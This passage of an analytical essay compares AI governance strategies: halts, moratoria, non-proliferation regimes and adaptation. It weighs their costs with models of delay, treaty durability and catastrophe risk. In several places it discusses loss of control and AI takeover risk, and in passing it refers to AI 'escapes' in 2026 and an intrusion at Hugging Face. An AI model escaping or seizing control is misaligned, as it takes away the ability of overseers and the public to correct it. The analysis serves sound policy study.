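*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises scenarios of this type, which it says all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt if disempowerment damages the institutions AI development relies on, since a failing economy would probably stop building data centres. But progress could continue if institutions kept working efficiently for purposes other than human ones. The disempowerment hypothesis is better as a description of a danger than as a forecast, because it gives no clear date or threshold for the loss of human control.

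A halt would not remove the danger either, because companies could still hand decisions to the AI systems the agreement permitted. But people would keep an advantage over AI in more kinds of work.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend better measurement of human influence, comprehensive regulation, international coordination and limits on the growth of AI's influence. These remedies are much less specific than the safeguards for restraint. They also cast doubt on whether adaptation can work without international agreement, because a country that kept people in charge at some expense would have to compete with countries that did not.

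### What delay costs

If advanced AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, delaying it would mean that people die or stay poor. Finke notes that this is why most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that delay may also carry a risk to civilisation.

State risk comes from living with an existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as people live with it. Transition risk comes from developing something new. If *H* is the yearly risk added up over time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*H*). Suppose civilisation has to pass through a stage with a state risk of 1% a year. Getting through it in 20 years instead of 40 lowers *H* from 0.4 to 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe from 33% to 18%. Staying at that stage permanently makes catastrophe certain eventually.

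Growth can also help because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so yearly risk might rise at first and fall later. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

This is a strong objection to stopping technology in general, but a weak one to restraining only AI. The 2024 result applies when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Rapid AI progress could resemble that case, and a halt on frontier training would still let people develop vaccines and repair software. Going faster may not change transition risk, but avoiding the most dangerous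 experiments does reduce it.

In his paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. On those figures, launching immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

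The choice is more realistic if developers can wait while safety improves. The best delay depends on the initial risk of a failed launch, how fast research reduces it, how many people die in the meantime, and how much people value distant years of life. In one case from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. At the start, waiting lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year. But people also have a 2.5% chance each year of dying before the launch. Those deaths count as a loss only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have worked, so the loss is about 2 points a year, or slightly less after counting the ordinary life people have while waiting. After 8.1 months the gain and the loss are equal, and further delay reduces life expectancy.

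The table shows how far the answer moves when one assumption changes.

| Case | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.1 months | 19% |
| Initial risk of 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Risk falls by half each year | 2.6 years | 3% |
| Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | None | 20% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Yearly death rate of 0.75% | About 11 years | 6% |

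The last row uses a figure from Carlsmith in the same formula. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over 40 remaining years, although most of those deaths are decades away. Eleven years is probably too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but eight months looks too short. The result depends too much on the assumed death rate to support a precise date.

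The old and the sick have most to gain from an early launch, and the young would lose less by waiting. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard also have less to lose, so prioritising the worst-off would favour going faster. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and he grants that choosing the best date would require weighing other considerations.

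In a more detailed model, Bostrom often finds it best to move quickly until the dangerous system exists, then pause before deploying it, because researchers would learn most from studying the system itself. This agrees with Amodei's view that safety work is more productive on capable models. But the strategy assumes that the developer can keep the system secure and inactive during the pause, and the escapes of 2026 give reason to doubt that.

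Delay also has ordinary economic costs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts extra computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Computing power grows fourfold a year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In the main scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is more productive, a delay of 7.5 months is enough and the loss is about 4%. If it is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, no policy can meet both the scenario's limit on risk and its one-year limit on delay. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, but the results suggest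 that a short, productive delay could cost customers little, and that the productivity of safety research matters more than the price of lost services.

### Why Carlsmith would still build the brakes

Carlsmith takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously but still thinks restraint could do more harm than good. He worries mainly that it could concentrate power and help authoritarian states gain ground. A clumsy attempt might also provoke a backlash without making AI any safer. And if a pause limited training while chips and methods kept improving, lifting it could bring several years of progress at once, giving society no chance to adapt gradually.

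Bostrom adds that a premature pause might seem pointless and discredit a later one that was needed. A pause could also cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to one another, or become a permanent ban that nobody chose.

Carlsmith answers opponents by asking what they would do if people could survive only by slowing down, assuming they accept that such cases are realistic. Without a way to slow down, he says, "our plan is to die." He therefore wants governments to acquire the ability to restrain AI, which he calls building the brakes, and to use it when the evidence calls for it. He does not think low odds of success justify giving up, because political will can change quickly. The Allies, for example, mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

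Carlsmith also tries to estimate how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Besides the yearly death rate of 0.75%, he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, the required reduction is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for a few years, while researchers solve the more tractable problems, but perhaps not for decades. The estimate leaves out the political harms he worries about, so it supports restraint only if governments can keep those small.

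The argument for being able to slow or stop AI development is more convincing than the argument for any particular use of that ability. But a government that can find every large computing cluster and order it to stop could also do so to silence a critic or favour a friendly company.

Carlsmith opposes abandoning alignment work to campaign for a ban, since a pause has little value unless somebody uses the time well. He wants the rules to apply again at each new level of capability, with a real chance of approval. He also rejects very high absolute standards for resuming, such as formal proof of safety. By his reasoning, governments should let development continue once another year of waiting would do more harm than good, even if AI still poses a significant risk. Scher and colleagues want expert agreement before development resumes, which could keep a halt in force well past that point.

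## How published comparisons rank the outcomes

Several analysts have compared a halt, adaptation, and other strategies, such as a race by one country to dominate AI. They reach different conclusions, partly because they use different criteria and partly because they disagree about how hard advanced AI would be to control.

### Comparing strategies by the catastrophes they risk

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, compares four scenarios. In the "off switch and halt" scenario, governments build the monitoring, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually use them. In the "US national project" scenario, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI elsewhere. In the "light touch" scenario, companies continue to operate with little interference, much as they do today. In the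 "threat of sabotage" scenario, rival countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt dangerous projects.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario by its risk of four kinds of catastrophe. One is bad lock-in, in which harmful conditions such as a worldwide dictatorship become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
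| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They favour the halt and consider the other three unacceptably dangerous. MIRI's *Summary*, from April 2026, repeats this view and recommends building the off switch first if a halt is not yet politically feasible.

MIRI's verdict depends heavily on its belief that anyone who builds superintelligence soon will probably lose control of it. MIRI rejects the national project even if the United States wins the race, because it expects the AI systems to end up with power. A reader who put the chance of losing control at 2% would have much less reason to call the alternatives unacceptable.

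The halt would still rank first without the loss-of-control column, because its ratings in the other three columns are at least as good as those of every alternative. This lead is less impressive than it looks because the ratings assume that the halt works. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks, but they do not include the chance of failure in the ratings. An attempted halt that ended in a secret race would carry risks closer to those of the national project.

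The light touch is also a poor stand-in for adaptation. Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan all want governments to invest in defences, which a light-touch government might never do. Barnett and Scher do consider adding defensive acceleration (developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones), but they are pessimistic because the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and biological weapons seem easier to make than to stop. Still, their roughly 400 research questions include what long-run success would look like, and whether it could lead to a stable world with many powerful actors. Their high rating for misuse therefore applies more to neglected adaptation than to well-funded adaptation.

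They also doubt that light regulation could last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armed forces and economies. The sudden White House ban on foreign use of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 supports that prediction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares similar options but reaches a different conclusion. It rejects a hands-off policy, a voluntary moratorium and a race for monopoly, and favours its own plan for deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under that kind of deterrence as high. Much of the disagreement is about whether threats would keep the peace, and neither side has a close precedent to settle it. The paper's objection to a moratorium applies to a voluntary one, not to a treaty with inspections.

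### How the ranking changes with alignment and time

Other analysts say the ranking depends on how hard it is to align powerful AI and how soon AI could fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. They compare three strategies. Under cooperative development, regulation and international standards keep careful developers ahead, and their systems help build defences before dangerous abilities spread. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small alliance wins the race and then polices the technology. A global moratorium stops development above a set level.

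The table gives a simplified version of their preferences.

| Difficulty of alignment | Less than 5 years away | 5 to 20 years away | More than 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with strong institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
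| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

A moratorium does best when alignment is very hard, because it then matters little who wins the race. But if there are decades left to work on alignment, ordinary research might solve even very hard problems, so a moratorium could use up political support too early.

These preferences assume that all three strategies are possible and that the reader starts out indifferent between them. The same analysts think a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve and warn that a failed one could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers more than others.

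Forecasts are too uncertain for governments to know which column they are in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. In the latest large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which falls in the last column. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends fell in the 2030s, mostly in the middle column, while some leaders of AI companies expected such systems within one to four years. Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Even with a single definition, changing how a survey frames the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, enough to change the recommended strategy.

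Progress in 2026 gives more weight to the first column, where the choice is mostly between strategic advantage and a moratorium. Alignment matters most in that case, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face suggests that it is at least not easy with present methods. This strengthens the case for a moratorium but doesn't make its adoption more likely.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one date. They look for strategies that can adapt to new objectives and surprises and withstand shocks. Cooperative development does well by this standard because governments could tighten it into a moratorium. A race for strategic advantage does badly because, once rivals had begun racing, it would be hard to convince them that the race was over.

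*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, A to E, that require progressively less political will. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Yet he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend more on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The percentages are one researcher's judgments, but they illustrate why the safest outcome may not be the best one to work towards. If an extra million dollars raised the chance of Plan A from 1% to 1.1%, spending it on making a likelier plan safer might do more good.

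### What the great powers would accept

Emery-Xu and colleagues start from what the major powers would accept given their security concerns, and draw three kinds of regime from the nuclear age.

| Regime | Who may develop the most advanced AI | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | A small club of states | Strong precedent and less intrusive monitoring | Members may keep racing one another |
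| Verifiable limits | Any state, up to a ceiling | Also reduces the dangers of development itself | Great powers have never accepted a close equivalent |
| International monopoly | One international body | No need to inspect every training run | Someone could seize or misuse the body's power |

In the non-proliferation regime, club members would keep chips and models away from everyone else and agree on how to use their own. The club could compensate excluded countries by giving them access to its models but not the weights. Great powers would give up little, and tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home.

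This regime works best if the rewards for taking further risks eventually level off, as they did for nuclear weapons. If every improvement in AI remained valuable, the club's members would always have a reason to neglect safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' choice of regime depends heavily on which of these happens, and they do not think anyone can yet tell.

Their case against verifiable limits is historical. In a list of arms-control treaties going back to 1868, they find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They exclude the Biological Weapons Convention because the great powers had nuclear weapons as a substitute and because biological weapons could harm the side that used them. The second reason offers some encouragement to supporters of a halt, since leaders who believed that superintelligence would escape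 from whoever built it might see it as more like a biological weapon than a missile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also object that a ceiling could keep many countries close together, each a short distance from a breakthrough. A leader far ahead of its rivals would have less need to cut corners. This objection is strongest against a ceiling set just below the dangerous level.

An international monopoly on advanced AI would revive the approach of the American proposal in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Inspectors would check that nobody else had enough computing power to build advanced AI, so they would not need to know how each country used its computers. To prevent abuse, the monopoly could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. That might reassure governments, but it would also let any one of those powers make demands by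 threatening an attack.

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible of three regimes but conclude that it is too soon to say which would work best. They recommend steps that would help with all three, such as developing ways to track advanced chips.

Belfield combines similar institutions into one system. Countries would regulate their own frontier developers, an international agency would check those rules, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. The United States and its allies could also pool their frontier training in a joint project. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever-larger training runs, perhaps reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker otherwise. Some frontier models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, so this assumption looks weaker than it did in 2024.

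### What would count as success

Besides feasibility, Convergence Analysis asks that each plan be a theory of victory, which combines an endgame that meets the group's standard of lasting safety with a believable strategy for reaching it. The strategy has to specify what people should do, and it should work even if some assumptions about AI turn out to be wrong.

Convergence Analysis applies this standard to a moratorium, defensive acceleration and an "AI leviathan", a single powerful AI system or AI-equipped agency that stops anyone from building a dangerous rival. A moratorium would be safe while it held, but would need unprecedented international coordination. A leviathan could enforce a moratorium, but a mistake in its design might be impossible to correct. Defensive acceleration would keep more options open, but private companies have weak incentives to prioritise defence, and it is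 often unclear whether a new technology will help attackers or defenders more.

The group does not say which approach is best. It suggests that defensive acceleration might work better alongside something like a moratorium than alone, which makes the distinction between restraint and adaptation less clear.

### The options against the three tests

None of these comparisons uses exactly the tests of incentives, robustness and irreversibility. The comparison below applies those tests to the main options, with similar options combined.

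| Option | Incentives | Robustness | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | Good only if leaders fear losing control and inspectors can catch cheats in time | Weak against cheaper training and changes of government | Low: a country can resume training |
| Pacing or cooperative development | Fair: members keep advancing, but each gains by going a little faster | Fair: members can revise the limits, but sudden progress could outrun them | Low for the limits, high for capabilities already released |
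| Non-proliferation club | Good for members, poor for excluded countries | Good only if the rewards of further risk level off | Medium: members can share chips or models with outsiders |
| International monopoly | Poor at first, better once the monopoly is far ahead | Vulnerable to capture and to rivals that need less computing power | Potentially high |
| Dominance by one country | Good for the winner, but rivals have strong reasons to interfere | Poor during the race and unknown afterwards | Potentially very high |
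| Mutual threats of sabotage | Good only if the threats are credible | Poor if governments misread one another or miss a hidden project | Low |
| Diffusion with adaptation | Good: no country has to give up a capability | Good against attacks a society can survive, poor against those it cannot | High for capabilities, low for defences |

A halt does worst in the first column, where diffusion does best. That could change, because a moratorium serves a state's own interests once losing control would do enough harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments may be closer to that point than most people assume. It cites growing public concern, including a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. But a leader can share this concern and still think that losing the race would be worse. Trump's dismissal of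 the danger in September 2026 also shows that such trends may have little effect on one important government's decisions.

The outcomes that would be hardest to reverse include the spread of dangerous models and dominance by one country. To avoid that dominance, Barnett and Scher want countries to build an off switch for AI development together, before one country can impose its own on the rest.

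### What happens if restraint fails

Even temporary restraint could be valuable, and a simple model helps show how valuable. Suppose restraint has the same chance *p* of breaking down each year. It then survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and lasts 1/*p* years on average.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 500 years |
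| 2% | 82% | 36% | 50 years |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 20 years |

Only the first row meets Convergence Analysis's standard of several hundred years. Past treaties fit the other rows better. The Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, START I, New START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have been in force for a combined total of about 180 years. Four of the six have ended, a rate of about 2.2% a year. Those four all limited weapons that great powers wanted for themselves, and their rate alone is about 5.5%. These rates are only a rough guide because the sample is small and hand-picked, and the START treaties reached their expiry dates rather than collapsing.

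The same arithmetic applies to catastrophe after dangerous capabilities spread. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, a society has a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without one. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years falls to 36%.

The 2% chance that restraint breaks down and the 2% chance of catastrophe produce the same figures, but the events are very different. When restraint breaks down, people still have a chance to adapt. A fair comparison therefore has to include what happens next. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe during restraint and a yearly risk *c* after it ends. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* years is:

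(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *p* × [(1 − *c*)ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] / (*p* − *c*)

The first term covers cases where restraint lasts throughout, and the second covers cases where it breaks down but the world still avoids catastrophe. If *p* and *c* are equal, the second term becomes *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Path over 50 years | If restraint breaks down at 2% a year | If restraint breaks down at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint, 1% yearly risk from the start | 61% | 61% |
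| Restraint, then 1% yearly risk | 85% | 74% |
| Restraint, then 0.5% yearly risk | 92% | 86% |
| Restraint, then 2% yearly risk | 74% | 56% |

Restraint can be worthwhile even if it would probably fail one day. Restraint with a 5% chance of breaking down each year has only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, but it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 74%. If people use the time to build defences that halve the later risk, that chance rises to 86%.

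The last row shows that short-lived restraint would leave people worse off than no restraint if it ended in a sudden burst of progress or a hostile race that doubled the yearly risk. A government should therefore consider how restraint would end as well as how long it might last.

Safety research during restraint may reduce later risk less than expected. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that developers who mainly value their own survival can be expected to accept larger gambles than would be good for humanity. Spreading better safety methods might therefore encourage some of them to deploy systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

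The model understates the risks of restraint because it leaves out the possibility of a war over enforcement, a secret project or inspectors abusing their power. If those risks totaled 1% a year, restraint would have no advantage over a diffusion path with a constant 1% annual risk, unless it lowered the risk afterward.

The model also understates adaptation's prospects, because it assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If the risk started at 1% and society's defences cut it by a tenth each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years would be about 90%, which is higher than for several of the restraint paths in the table. Unlike a constant risk, one that keeps falling fast enough may never lead to catastrophe. Whether defences could improve that quickly depends partly on how often frontier AI produces new threats. A constant yearly risk also describes misuse better than loss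 of control, because much of the risk of losing control may come at the moment someone builds a sufficiently capable system.

Restraint can collapse into diffusion much more easily than governments can restore it, because nobody can recall published weights. Suppose restraint has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. If governments had the same yearly chance of restoring it after a breakdown, restraint would be in force about half the time in the long run. If their chance were only 0.5%, it would be in force about 9% of the time. If they could never restore it, it would eventually end permanently.

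This asymmetry is a reason to try restraint before letting a dangerous capability spread, since a government that starts with restraint can still allow the spread later. That reason is weaker if restraint would require large sacrifices or is likely to fail badly. The asymmetry also applies to each capability separately. Publishing a model that can find software flaws makes that ability permanently available, but governments can still limit a more dangerous model that nobody has built yet.

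### Mixed outcomes

Barnett and Scher expect reality to combine parts of their four scenarios. The frontier could plausibly be limited while older capabilities spread. Emery-Xu and colleagues' non-proliferation club could develop this way if its members released models that no longer seemed dangerous.

The most detailed mixed proposal is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would ban runaway self-improvement and keep the process reversible, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who produced an interview about the plan. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly under inspection, and people would have broad access to AI throughout.

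Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's six authors, wants AI companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work. Such openness is nearly the opposite of the MIRI treaty's restrictions on research. It makes it harder for one company to gain a secret lead, but it also lets every country with enough chips learn how to build better models. Plan A therefore relies heavily on controlling the chips.

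Under Plan A, the world economy might double in size every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. Hospitals, courts and schools would have to adapt to far faster change than they ever have, even with superintelligence still years away. Kokotajlo calls Plan A the least bad plan he knows of.

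The survival model can represent a mixed outcome by adding some risk during restraint. For example, older capabilities might cause a 0.3% yearly risk of catastrophe while the frontier is limited, rising to 1% if the limit breaks down. With a 2% yearly chance of breakdown, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 50 years is 76%, compared with 85% if there is no risk while the limit holds and 61% under unrestricted diffusion. The advantage of restraint disappears if older capabilities account for most of the risk.

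Restraint and adaptation are therefore more useful as options for each capability than as competing forecasts for the whole world. People can adapt to widely available hacking tools while governments prevent anyone from training superintelligence. One country could fund hospital backups, accept inspections of its largest data centres and delay the release of models that help with biological weapons.

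But the two approaches conflict over models that greatly speed up AI research, since publishing one might make a limit on the frontier impossible to enforce. Barnett and Scher ask what level of AI proliferation would make an off switch infeasible. They suggest a fivefold speedup in AI research as a possible threshold but do not settle on it, and the right figure would depend on how many chips inspectors could find. A mixed outcome can last only if governments identify such models before developers release them.
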